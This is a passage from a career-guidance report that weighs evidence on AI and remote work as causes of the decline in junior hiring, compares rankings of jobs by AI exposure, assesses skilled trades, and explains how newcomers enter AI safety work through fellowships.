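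The two explanations are hard to separate because remote work and AI affect many of the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants are among the most exposed to both, while electricians and janitors are among the least. A study that looks only at AI could therefore attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, taken from online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They first tested exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately. For each, moving from an occupation one standard deviation below average exposure to one that was one standard deviation above predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank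 sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

They also compared firms whose mix of occupations made them similarly suited to remote work and AI. The firms that advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 hired relatively fewer juniors in 2023–25. This evidence is useful because it relies on what employers did, rather than on guesses about which jobs could move online. But firms that chose remote work may still have differed in other ways, such as how badly they needed experienced staff.

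Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on their ADP payroll data, following Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires, so the choice of data seems to matter more than the statistical method. Online CVs leave out many people, and the payroll data covers only ADP's clients. The two groups also define junior workers differently, Brynjolfsson and colleagues by age and Lambert and Schindler by the seniority of the job.

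### What would settle the dispute

Occupations that score high on either AI exposure or remote work and low on the other give the clearest test of which caused the decline. Bank tellers and receptionists must work in person, but AI can do many of their tasks. Lawyers and family therapists can work from home and are less exposed to AI. If remote work caused the decline, young tellers should be doing well and young therapists badly. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations even where remote work was impractical, which supports the AI explanation. The test is weak, though, because few occupations fit this description.

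Later data should help separate the effects of AI and remote work, because much of the move to remote work was over by 2023, while AI has kept improving. If remote work caused the gap, it should level off once employers have adjusted, but it should keep widening if AI is the cause. The ADP gap grew between July 2025 and June 2026, a period mostly outside Lambert and Schindler's data. That growth is some evidence that AI is the cause, but firms can take years to change whom they hire, so remote work could still be widening the gap.

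Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people hand over whole tasks to AI from those where they use it to check, learn or improve their own work. Young people's employment fell mainly in the occupations where people handed over whole tasks. Remote work or a general slump in graduate hiring wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

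Comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't can be misleading, because successful firms may be quicker to buy AI. In a study of nearly 22,000 firms by the payments company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs, the biggest spenders on AI increased their workforce by about 10% in two years, mostly through entry-level hiring. They spent only about $33 per employee a month, and it's hard to believe that so little spending caused so much growth.

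Remote work and AI may each explain part of the decline in junior hiring. According to Forked Lightning, remote work began the decline by splitting office jobs into separate written tasks that AI could later take over. This fits the timing, since remote work can explain why junior hiring began to fall before ChatGPT, and AI is the more likely cause of a gap that was still widening in 2026.

If remote work is the main cause, an internship or first job in an office with experienced colleagues would solve much of the problem, and employers could learn to train people remotely. If AI is the main cause, first jobs may become scarcer with each new model, and a student who enrols now will be looking for one in three or four years. An in-person placement is worth looking for because it helps in both cases.

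### How to read a list of AI-proof careers

Many students will look up a career in a ranking of jobs by AI exposure. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compared six such rankings and built a seventh. The table shows the new ranking and five of the other six.

| Year | How the model scores an occupation | Two most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, then extended the result to others by how much creativity, dexterity and social skill they need | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter |
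| 2018 | Online workers rated how well machine learning suits each work activity | Mechanical drafter, mortician |
| 2020 | Software matched job tasks to the titles of AI patents | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician |
| 2021 | Survey respondents judged which human abilities ten kinds of AI could help with | Genetic counsellor, financial examiner |
| 2024 | GPT-4 rated how much of each task a language model could do alone | Telephone operator, telemarketer |
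| 2026 (Steele and Cruz) | Records of what people used Claude and ChatGPT for in 2025 | Database warehouse specialist, business intelligence analyst |

The remaining model, from two Anthropic researchers, combines data on Claude use with a judgement of which tasks a language model can do. It gives an average exposure of 8%, compared with 32% for the 2024 model and 24% for Steele and Cruz's own model.

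The rankings of occupations by exposure differ as much as the averages do. The three oldest have little in common with each other or with the later ones. In the 2017 ranking, well-paid occupations were generally less exposed and manual work was among the most exposed. In every ranking since 2020, higher pay goes with higher exposure, and most place manual work among the least exposed. A school-leaver who chose an office career in 2017 because manual jobs seemed likely to be automated would have received the opposite advice a few years later.

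Steele and Cruz's own ranking shows how much such scores depend on assumptions, because they applied percentages they chose themselves to real usage data. They started with 1.9 million queries that people and businesses sent to Claude during one week in August 2025, each matched to one of about 17,700 job tasks. They assumed that AI could do 80% of the work for the most common group of tasks, 70%, 60% and 50% for the next groups, and 5% for tasks with no queries, which made up 85% of the total. They lowered the figure to 40% for 223 tasks, mostly in teaching, counselling and scholarly writing, where people used Claude much more as an assistant than as a replacement. They scored ChatGPT use in a similar way, using much broader categories of work, and averaged the two results.

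To avoid relying on one set of assumptions, they put the models on a common scale and averaged five. They left out the 2017 model because it was the oldest and most unusual, and the Anthropic researchers' model because it was very similar to their own. Averaging works well when models measure the same thing with unrelated errors, but these models partly measure different things. An occupation can end up in the middle because it scores as very safe in one model and at very high risk in another.

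They then sorted 863 occupations by whether their pay in 2022 and their average exposure were above or below the median. Healthcare practice, which includes doctors, nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists, had the most occupations with high pay and low exposure. Most occupations in management, finance, computing, engineering, law and education combined high pay with high exposure. Average exposure was highest in jobs that usually require a bachelor's degree. Jobs that require less education, including the skilled trades, had the largest share of well-paid occupations with low exposure.

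The healthcare result deserves some weight because it combines several methods and fits what AI still does badly, such as examining and treating a patient in person. But it is less decisive than it sounds, partly because Steele and Cruz count occupations. Medicine has many separately listed specialities, so the count is a poor guide to how many jobs there are. The highest-paid occupations, mostly doctors and chief executives, are also close to the median for exposure, so a small change in the scores could move some of them out of the safe group. Genetic counsellors work in healthcare, yet they are at the top of the 2021 ranking.

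### What exposure scores cannot predict

A high score means AI can help with much of the work, which can increase or reduce the number of people employed. Steele and Cruz give the example of an analyst who produces ten reports using software. If the software becomes twice as good but the work still depends on the analyst just as much, output rises to about 13. The firm will keep all its analysts only if clients buy a third more reports at the lower price. If clients buy twice as many, it will need to hire.

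Demand for workers can also change direction. The number of bank tellers in the United States grew between 1975 and 2010 even as cash machines spread, because banks opened more branches and had tellers sell financial products. Steele and Cruz note that teller jobs fell by two-thirds after people began banking on their phones. An exposure score calculated in 1990 could not have predicted both the growth and the fall.

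AI's effect on pay depends on which tasks it automates. Steele and Cruz cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that automating the easy parts of a job tends to raise wages and reduce the number of workers, because only experts can do what remains. Automating the difficult parts lets more people do the job and pushes wages down. Two occupations with the same AI exposure score can therefore have opposite prospects.

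The scores also don't predict when anything will happen. Steele and Cruz's usage data come from the summer of 2025, before AI became much better at writing software on its own in early 2026. Their ranking is a reasonable guide to slow or partial change, but fast automation would soon make the differences between office jobs' current scores irrelevant.

### Learning skills that AI then takes over

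A student also depends on the university to teach the right things. *Training for Obsolescence?* describes a planner who has to divide a school's teaching time between two skills, such as programming and negotiation, and who overlooks AI's later effect on wages.

Suppose an hour of teaching produces ten units of either programming or negotiation skill, and employers pay €1 per unit (invented figures). AI tutors raise the programming figure to 15 units an hour, but AI at work cuts the pay for each of those units to €0.50. An hour of programming lessons is now worth €7.50, but a school that still uses the old price values it at €15 and moves time away from negotiation, which is still worth €10 an hour. In the model, the gap between what this school teaches and what a well-informed school would teach keeps growing as AI spreads.

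This conclusion follows from the assumption that AI helps most in teaching the skills it also replaces, and the only direct evidence for that is a small survey. Twenty educators each rated how much AI would help in teaching eight skills, covering 90 skills between them. Their ratings correlated moderately (0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1) with a language model's ranking of the skills AI was most likely to replace within five to ten years. Step-by-step skills with checkable answers scored high on both. These are only the opinions of a few teachers and an AI model, so they make the problem plausible but don't show that any university is teaching the wrong skills.

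In another version of the model, basic programming keeps some value because people need it to direct and check AI, and expertise still pays well. People who can write ordinary code but can't design or supervise a complex system compete directly with AI. If so, a student would do better to either learn the basics alongside another subject or go far enough to become an expert. Low pay for this middle group is again an assumption, though the decline in entry-level hiring fits it. Becoming an expert also takes longer, so it is the riskier choice for anyone who expects transformative AI soon.

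### Choosing a subject

Students' fears are easiest to see in computer science, where many American departments reported fewer undergraduates in autumn 2025 after more than a decade of growth. AI that writes code may have deterred students, but technology companies had also been laying people off and hiring fewer juniors since 2022. Enrolment also fell steeply after the dot-com crash of 2000, for reasons unrelated to AI. Enrolment figures can't separate these causes, and even students who cite AI may be reacting to news about layoffs that had other causes.

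Switching from computer science to another office subject may not help much. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations, their estimate for young workers hardly changed. A student who moves to accounting or marketing to avoid AI could face the same shortage of entry-level jobs with less technical skill. If many students made the same switch, it would also cause the crowding that Palazzo describes in paths that look safe.

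The evidence is strongest for healthcare degrees, but they vary greatly in length. A nursing student can qualify in three or four years. A future doctor usually needs five or six years in Europe and eight in the United States, followed by several more of supervised training. Someone who expects a high chance of transformative AI by 2032 would spend most of the time until then training if they chose medicine. A nurse who enrolled on the same day would have been earning for two or three years by then. Both would also need to like looking after sick people, which exposure scores don't measure.

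For students who don't want to work in healthcare, how a course is taught may matter as much as its subject. A degree that includes laboratory work, supervised practice or a year in industry gives them some of the tacit knowledge that employers still want, and introduces them to people who might hire them. Courses with the same name can differ a lot in this respect. Before accepting a place, a student can ask what share of last year's graduates found a job that uses the degree, and how many of them had worked for that employer as students.

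## Whether a skilled trade is safer

An apprentice gets paid practice beside an experienced worker from the start, which many new graduates now struggle to find. Trades are also among the occupations least exposed to AI in most recent rankings. But those rankings mainly measure what software can do, so we can learn little from them about robots, future pay or how many other people will also choose a trade.

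The main reason to expect trade work to last is that it happens in cramped, unpredictable places. A plumber in an old house has to find a leak behind a wall, guess how somebody ran the pipes decades ago, and change the plan when a fitting snaps. In *The Jobs AI Can't Do*, the economist David Autor argues that such work is very hard for robots because it combines judgement with dexterity in surroundings that keep changing. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* adds that training data for robots is scarce. Language models learned to write from the internet, which holds no comparable record of physical movement. Companies have to collect that data by building real robots and having them move around, which is slow and expensive.

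### Pay, training and injuries

The table gives official American figures for three trades. The figures for job openings for plumbers and air-conditioning technicians come from Kueter's (2026) radio report in *Trading Up*, which cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Trade | Median yearly pay | Usual training | Expected openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | $63,190 (May 2025) | Four- or five-year apprenticeship, with a licence in most states | 72,700 |
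| Plumber or pipefitter | $62,970 (May 2024) | Four- or five-year apprenticeship, with a licence in most states | Nearly 35,000 |
| Heating and air-conditioning technician | $59,810 (May 2024) | Course of six months to two years, then training on the job | 48,000 |

Most of the openings that Kueter calls new jobs come from electricians retiring or changing occupation. The Bureau expects the number of electricians to grow by 75,900 in the ten years to 2035, or about 7,600 a year, which accounts for only a tenth of the openings. A beginner can fill either kind, and retirements will continue even if a building boom ends.

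The median electrician earns about $1,215 a week. The median graduate earned $1,543 a week in 2024, which was 27% more than the electrician and 66% more than the median for people who had stopped after high school. The comparison with electricians is rough, since the electrician and graduate medians come from different surveys and neither accounts for differences in ability.

Some apprenticeships pay much better than these medians suggest. NPR's *She went to college to become a social worker* (2026) describes a union programme in Columbus, Ohio, where hourly pay starts at $23 and rises in steps to $46. One apprentice, 36-year-old Ashley Baukman, has a social work degree and about $80,000 of student debt. Six months into her training, she earns just over $25 an hour, more than she did as a social worker.

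People can also pay for a course. Electrician training at a Manhattan trade school costs about $18,000 and takes seven months on average, according to The Straits Times' *‘Job forever’*. Graduates can start work as helpers, but getting a licence usually takes years of supervised experience.

The same article reports that electricians' average salary rose by 55% between 2015 and 2025. The Bureau's national median rose by only 22%, from $51,880 to $63,190 in May 2025. Consumer prices rose by about 35% in that time, so by this measure an electrician in the middle of the pay range could buy roughly 10% less than a decade earlier. The median may understate what an individual electrician gained, because newcomers with low pay pull it down. The Bureau also pools three years of employer surveys, so a recent jump in wages would show up late.

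Trade work is more dangerous than office work. American construction had 9.6 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2023, compared with 3.5 across all industries. Construction employers reported 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers, close to the private-sector average, but office industries such as finance report well under one. The construction figures include roofers, who face more danger than most electricians or plumbers. Decades of kneeling and lifting also damage knees and backs.

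### Demand from data centres

Companies that build data centres for AI have added a lot to the demand for electricians. The Columbus programme had 500 apprentices in 2022 and has more than 800 now. Its director told NPR that some projects pay $5 or $10 an hour above the union rate, and others pay double for all overtime. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a single data centre can need up to 1,500 workers at the peak of construction. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, models the labour that AI infrastructure will require, and demand rises suddenly even in its conservative scenarios.

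OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says the company's data centres alone will employ 20% of the current skilled-trade workforce, according to The Washington Post's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026). OpenAI needs those workers, so his figure is better treated as a recruiting pitch than a forecast.

The boom should last longest if AI advances quickly, which is also when an office career is most at risk. If progress stalls, investors may stop paying for new data centres, and electricians will have to look for other building work. Running a data centre also takes far fewer electricians than building one. Politicians could interrupt construction too. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants a conditional moratorium on new centres. Mike Hansen, another of the Columbus apprentices, expects plenty of work in hospitals, schools and factories whatever happens. The high share of openings that come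 from retirement partly supports his view.

### Whether AI is behind the rise in enrolment

Some young people have changed course because of AI. Keon Davis was studying marketing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison when ChatGPT came out, and he soon saw it automate tasks from his summer internship. Yoder (2026) reports in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* that this was one reason he became a primary-school teacher instead. Ryder Perry, 22, left a computer science course to train as an electrician after watching AI tools improve, according to Newsmax's *AI Fears Prompt Gen Z to Take up Blue-Collar Jobs* (2026).

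It is much harder to tell how many others are like them. Yoder found little research on the question. The most quoted statistic, reported in Marketplace's *AI is pushing young people toward the trades* (2025) and many other articles, is that enrolment in trade-focused two-year programmes has grown by almost 20% since 2020. The figure comes from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, which collects enrolment records from American colleges.

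The figure covers more than the trades. The Clearinghouse sorts whole colleges by how vocational their courses are, so the figure includes trainee nurses and hairdressers as well as electricians. The group of colleges also changes over time, since many two-year colleges have begun to offer bachelor's degrees and moved into another category.

The starting year creates a bigger problem. American community colleges lost about 10% of their students in autumn 2020, when the pandemic closed workshops and laboratories. If vocational colleges lost the same share and the comparison starts that autumn, a 20% rise would leave enrolment only 8% above its level before the drop. A comparison that starts in spring 2020 would avoid most of this distortion, but the news reports give only the year.

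Some of the growth also came too early for AI to have caused it. Federal data in WSFL's *Gen Z trades tech for tools* show that trade-school enrolment rose by about 5% from 2020 to 2023 while undergraduate enrolment fell by nearly 1%, but ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. In Virginia, the number of registered apprenticeships has grown sixfold in ten years, so employers there were expanding them well before ChatGPT's release.

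If fear of AI were the main cause, growth should have sped up as the fear spread. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, Yoder reports. Yet enrolment in short certificate courses at all colleges grew by only 1.9% in autumn 2025, according to CC Daily's *Good fall enrollment growth, but…* (2026). Community-college certificate programmes had grown by 28.3% since autumn 2021, or more than 6% a year on average. (Michigan Public (2026) gave a similar figure, 28%, as growth in a single year.)

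Courses for mechanics and repairers did better. Their two-year enrolment grew by 10.4% in autumn 2025 and by 22.9% since autumn 2023, according to University Business' *Community colleges, certificates shine as fall enrollment hits 3-year stride*. It must therefore have grown by about 11% in the first year, so growth was fast but did not accelerate. Both figures come from a preliminary count, when half the colleges had reported. Certificate growth was 6.6% in that count but only 1.9% in the final report.

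High-school pupils taking college classes early made up 38.4% of the growth at community colleges in autumn 2025, according to *Fall 2025 enrollment data*. Cost also matters. CBS News' *As AI threatens white-collar work, more young Americans choose blue-collar careers* describes a survey from Jobber, a company that sells software to tradespeople. More than 57% of young respondents named student debt as a concern about college, and 77% said it was important that their future job be hard to automate. The graduates NPR met in Columbus mostly talked about poor pay in their previous careers.

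AI has probably raised enrolment since 2023, perhaps by a few of the 20 percentage points. The rise is therefore not good evidence that large numbers of well-informed people chose a trade after studying AI forecasts.

### Robots may follow soon after AGI

AGI could also help design robots, so the advantage of manual work might not last long, though building enough robots would still take time. 80,000 Hours estimates that automating all manual jobs would take about a billion robots, while factories currently make millions. If factories made five million suitable robots in the first year and doubled output every year, the total would pass a billion in the eighth year.

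Electricians could lose their jobs well before then. The Bureau's projections imply that the United States has about 840,000 electricians, so the first year's robots would outnumber them several times. Owners would send the robots wherever labour was scarcest and most expensive, and data-centre wiring might be among the first jobs they were given.

According to the blog Live in the Future, robots in commercial use already drill ceilings from digital plans, lay more than 200 blocks an hour, paint interiors and excavate. Each repeats one kind of task, which is easiest on a large new site where the plans match the building. None of them can trace a fault through the wiring of a 70-year-old house. If robots keep spreading this way, they will reach data centres, where electrical work is best paid today, before they reach repairs in old homes. The best-paid work may therefore be automated first.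 An apprentice who expects fast automation has a reason to learn repair and fault-finding as well as new installation.

An apprentice benefits even if robots arrive only shortly after office automation. Suppose AI takes over most office work in 2030 and robots take over electrical work in 2035 (both dates are invented). Someone who starts a four-year apprenticeship in 2027 would get four years of apprentice wages and four years of full pay. Someone who starts a four-year degree that year would graduate in 2031 with no office job to go to. If the robots arrived in 2031 instead, the apprentice would get no years of full pay but would still have earned money throughout training. Fast progress in robotics would mean a trade isn't safe for life, but it wouldn't make a degree the better choice.

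### AI instructions, new competitors and poorer customers

AI could also reduce tradespeople's pay without robots. An untrained person with a camera and an earpiece might be able to follow an AI's instructions for replacing a boiler part or finding a blown circuit. Autor and Thompson's finding on automating the difficult part of a job suggests that pay would then fall.

Much of what makes a trade difficult is knowledge. The Columbus apprentices learn to bend steel conduit using trigonometry, which AI does easily, though a person must still bend the tube. An experienced electrician's skill at diagnosing faults is probably more vulnerable to AI than the manual skill of fixing them. AI could guide a less trained worker through a headset, although licensing slows this down and customers may not trust such a worker near their gas supply. 80,000 Hours recommends specialised trades over general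 labouring because they take longer to learn, which limits competition. If AI instructions cut the learning time from five years to two, electricians would lose some of that protection.

Displaced office workers may also compete for trade jobs. American universities award about two million bachelor's degrees a year, and if 5% of those graduates became electricians, they would outnumber the yearly openings in the trade. The head of a staffing firm told Fortune (2026) that electrician and technician roles in AI infrastructure suit laid-off tech workers, though she has an interest in saying so because her firm recruits for these jobs.

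Crowding will affect beginners first. Kueter reports that most trade classes at one Virginia community college are full, and that the electrical and air-conditioning programmes have waiting lists. The Columbus programme accepts people according to how many apprentices its contractors need. These limits protect qualified workers, at least for a few years, but a school-leaver who chooses a trade may not get a place. A student who wants to leave university for an apprenticeship would be safer securing the place first.

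Customers who lose their incomes will also spend less on their homes. They have to fix a burst pipe, but they can postpone a new bathroom for years. American construction employment fell by more than a quarter between 2007 and early 2011, after a housing crash unrelated to automation. Tradespeople in a town full of laid-off office workers could see a similar drop in work.

Wages in the trades could instead rise if AI makes the economy much richer. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about a third of work tasks can be done remotely. Automating all of them would make the economy two to ten times larger, and 80,000 Hours thinks wages for the remaining tasks would probably rise about as much. In another of Epoch's models, wages rise about tenfold, then collapse in the late 2030s once machines can do everything. Wages never collapse in that model if people remain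 necessary for 1% of tasks.

These models describe wages across the economy, and a particular trade could do much worse. If the owners of AI companies get most of the new wealth, they will hire electricians for offices and expensive houses, while ordinary homeowners cut back. A tradesperson who can work for hospitals and factories as well as households would be better placed than one who relies on kitchen renovations. Mass redundancies in offices would be especially dangerous because they would crowd the trades with new workers and weaken demand at the same time.

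### When a student should retrain

Benjamin Todd thinks it makes little sense to tell a student who could go into consulting to become a plumber. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, he argued that people should first look at what each skill pays now, then ask how that will change. Office jobs like consulting pay far more than plumbing, so even if their wages fell while plumbers' wages rose, it might be a long time before plumbers earned more. He thinks such a student should look for office work that is harder for AI to do, such as jobs that depend on social skills, management or dealing with messy problems.

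He makes an exception for people who were already undecided between college and a trade. He thinks the argument for them to learn complex physical skills is stronger than it used to be, because those skills will take longer to automate. He expects that robots will eventually be able to do this work too, and recommends moving towards whatever is most valuable at the time instead of searching for one permanently safe career.

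How soon a trade pays more than office work depends heavily on how fast office pay falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that office work pays 100 a year and a trade pays 65, and that trade pay rises by 3% a year. If office pay falls by 5% a year, trade pay overtakes it after about five years. If office pay falls by 20% a year, this takes less than two years. The trade worker's total earnings take longer to catch up because the office worker earned more at first. Total earnings also depend on what training the person still needs, as the table shows.

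| Starting position | Office pay falls 5% a year | Office pay falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified for both jobs | Trade ahead in total after about 11 years | After under 4 years |
| About to graduate, and would need a four-year apprenticeship on half pay | After about 14 years | After about 7 years |
| Leaving school, and would need either four years at university or the same apprenticeship | Trade ahead throughout | Trade ahead throughout |

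Todd's advice is therefore strong for the student he has in mind, who is close to a well-paid job and would have to start again on low wages, but much weaker for an 18-year-old. The apprentice earns for four years while the student earns nothing, and by the time the student graduates, most of the pay gap has gone. If office pay stayed at 100 and trade pay at 65, though, the graduate would catch up in total earnings after less than four years of work and stay ahead for the rest of their career. Leaving tuition fees out of this calculation favours university, while leaving out promotions probably favours the trade, because office pay tends to rise more with experience.

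Most graduates also don't earn a consultant's salary. Median pay for graduates and electricians puts trade pay at about 79 at the start, instead of 65. If office pay fell by 5% a year, trade pay would then catch up in about three years.

Nobody has yet observed office pay falling by 5% a year. The ADP payroll data show a decline in young people's employment instead, and the 19% gap works out to nearly 6% a year. If a graduate's chance of getting an office job is falling at that rate, expected earnings from an office career could fall about as fast as in the example, even if salaries hold up. But the size of that gap is in doubt, so 5% is closer to a pessimistic estimate than a central one.

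### Vocational training over a whole career

*General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017) uses survey data from 11 countries to compare people who trained for particular occupations with people who received a general education. The vocational group found work more easily when young, but their advantage shrank with age, and from about 50 they were less likely to have a job. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems, such as Germany and Denmark.

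Hanushek and colleagues explain this by technological change, arguing that job-specific skills go out of date while a general education makes it easier to learn new ones. They compare people of different ages at one time, which assumes that the kind of person who chose vocational training did not change much between generations. They found similar patterns within occupational groups in German and Austrian data, so the result is less likely to come only from manual workers' bodies wearing out.

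The survey dates from the 1990s, when machines had replaced many factory workers and computers were creating office jobs. AI may reverse that pattern. A bookkeeper's skills could go out of date while a plumber's remain useful, so the plumber would have less need to adapt. The other half of the explanation, that a broad education can make it easier to learn an unfamiliar job, may still hold. But a broad education helps less if AI also automates the office jobs that the person could most easily learn.

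Evidence on retraining somewhat supports moving towards manual or in-person work. Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) describes a study of displaced American workers, mostly on low incomes, whose earnings rose after government-funded training. Those who aimed for jobs with low AI exposure earned more than those who aimed for highly exposed ones. The study didn't test whether people with a general education retrained more successfully, so it can't show whether the older pattern still applies.

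For an 18-year-old, any disadvantage at 50 would arrive around 2058. It would matter only if ordinary careers still exist then, and a tradesperson could use the three decades before that to move into management, start a business or return to education. The first few years, when vocational training has its clearest advantage, should matter more to someone who expects transformative AI soon.

A graduate can also enter a trade later. The graduates NPR interviewed in Columbus were in their thirties, and Hansen, who is 39, wishes he had considered a trade at 17. But if AI puts many office workers out of work at once, the waiting lists for apprenticeships will be longest just when the graduate needs a place.

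## Getting paid AI safety work without long experience

AI safety has no equivalent of an electrician's apprenticeship, in which trainees work towards a licence over a fixed number of years, so employers judge newcomers mainly by what they have already done. The field is therefore open to people without the usual credentials, but completing the preparation does not guarantee a job.

AI safety is a small field, but the total staff of its organisations grew by around 40% a year, from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to roughly 1,100 in 2025. About 600 of the 2025 total were in technical work and 500 in other roles. The count leaves out people who split their time between safety and other AI research, which may be one reason 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* gives a higher figure, "a few thousand".

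The number of people trying to enter the field has grown too. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers the safety and security vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board in the three years to March 2026, about 100 a month. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete fellowships in 2026, about twice the board's average yearly number of vacancies. The comparison is rough, because some jobs never reach the board and some people complete more than one fellowship. Still, it suggests that even those who get a fellowship will face competition for a first job.

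### The work and what employers ask for

Technical researchers test whether AI models behave dangerously, study how models reach their answers, and design ways to keep control of systems that might resist it. Much of the daily work is programming. The *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, asks for strong Python, basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, and the ability to learn quickly, but does not list a degree requirement. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they don't need a PhD, published papers or earlier machine-learning experience.

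Most competing applicants have a degree. At MATS, a well-known AI safety fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, only 2% of applicants in four rounds before summer 2026 had no college education, and between 20% and 28% had doctorates, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Having finished the degree is less important, as MATS reported that 48% of its winter 2023–24 fellows were still studying for one. *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, includes a fourth-year undergraduate, though he already helped to run his university's AI safety group and did contract work for METR.

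Policy staff study possible rules, brief officials, or work inside government. Employers look for clear writing, knowledge of how a particular government works, and enough technical understanding to explain AI to non-technical people. Some government jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a specific degree, and many are in Washington or Brussels. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes someone who expected to need years of preparation but found a job within three months of leaving software. That person already had a profession and warns that the story may not apply to anyone else, so a school-leaver can't count on finding work as quickly.

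Operations staff hire people, manage money and offices, and run events. Todd told Qureshi that organisations often name operations as one of their biggest shortages. The jobs still aren't easy to get. Adverts can attract hundreds of applicants, few of whom meet the requirements, and the most severe shortage is of experienced managers. Many of the jobs also require knowledge of the field. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* explains that a recruiter, for example, has to design work tests and judge whether a candidate's views fit the organisation's mission. Accounting and legal work needs professional training, but general operations work often doesn't need a particular degree, and applicants can use experience of running a student society or a conference as evidence of their ability.

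Todd also describes communications as a huge bottleneck. The work includes press relations, journalism, video and newsletters. A good portfolio can matter more than a degree, and a beginner can build one by publishing articles or videos without an employer, though getting paid for them is harder.

Security specialists protect AI models and research from theft and sabotage. Nearly half of the AI-company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board required information-security skills, yet few fellowships teach them. An ordinary cybersecurity job is therefore a sensible way into AI safety, and someone who never makes the move still has a profession.

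Across all these roles, employers want people who need little supervision. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. A few impressive projects could count as a track record, so long experience wasn't essential. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, mostly about technical work. Experienced researchers are so scarce that organisations have few people to train beginners, and are very selective about which ones they take. New graduates face much the same problem in other office jobs.

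### Pay during and after a fellowship

Fellowships pay better than most first jobs, but only for a few months.

| Fellowship | Length | Pay | What former fellows do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About ten weeks in autumn 2026 | $19,200 for the winter 2027 round, plus housing and food | 75% of pre-2026 fellows work in the field |
| Astra | Five months | $8,400 a month | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
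| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | $3,850 a week in the United States in mid-2026 | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time |

The Astra figures come from Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, and the MATS pay and employment figures come from MATS. Anthropic's weekly rate comes from *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the programme's page, so applicants should check the rate against the current advert.

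Pay afterwards depends at least as much on the employer as on the role. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, while leading AI companies offered safety researchers $300,000 or more. Few beginners get those jobs. Charities and think tanks pay much less, and junior policy, operations and communications staff in the United States often earn about $60,000 to $100,000. The lower end is close to the median pay of American electricians.

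Fellows have a high rate of employment in AI safety, around 80% across several programmes according to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* But the programmes selected them from a large number of applicants, and many of those chosen would probably have found work in the field without a fellowship. The estimate is also based on people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field have less reason to do.

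### From a first course to a first job

Todd recommends that Qureshi's listeners read *How to get into AI safety in 3 months*, a guide by Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours. It begins with a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, which takes about seven weeks at half an hour a day. By then the newcomer should be able to talk for 30 minutes with someone in the field about the main problems and a few proposed solutions.

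An introductory course gives the reading some structure and provides people to discuss it with. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 heads of organisations suggested ways to prepare for a job. The programmes they mentioned most often were courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, followed by the Talos Fellowship and then MATS.

The next step is a small project, which also tests whether the person likes the work. It could be a weekend spent repeating a published experiment, a response to a think-tank report, or an event for local students. Someone who dislikes the work can find that out before giving up a job or a university place. If the project goes well, they can attempt something more ambitious and publish it, because an employer may at first spend only a few minutes on each application. 80,000 Hours hired someone it had noticed because he built a career platform for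 the field, although he still had to pass several rounds of assessment.

Newcomers also need to meet people. Todd suggests they ask an organisation's staff how their skills could help, and what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. The answers are more useful than general career advice, and the conversation may lead to a reference. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of application data, found that referees from AI safety organisations were the kind most strongly associated with selection. People who live far from San Francisco, London or Washington have fewer chances to meet such referees, so an online course or a remote project with a mentor may be worth more to them.

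Most beginners should start with programmes that are less competitive than the top fellowships. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by how much preparation they expect and puts MATS in the most advanced group. MATS recommends the research programme SPAR or technical boot camps such as ARENA and ML4Good to people who want to strengthen their applications. Operations has fewer fellowships, so people who want that work may do better applying directly for jobs.

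A fellowship can lead straight to a job. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team right afterwards. Two other Astra fellows began the scenario that became *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, then founded the AI Futures Project with him. MATS fellows can also apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* says that about 80% of applicants get it. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports an alumni survey in which 32 people said the programme improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it strengthened their CV, and 24 said it gave them professional contacts. The survey was voluntary and attracted mainly successful alumni.

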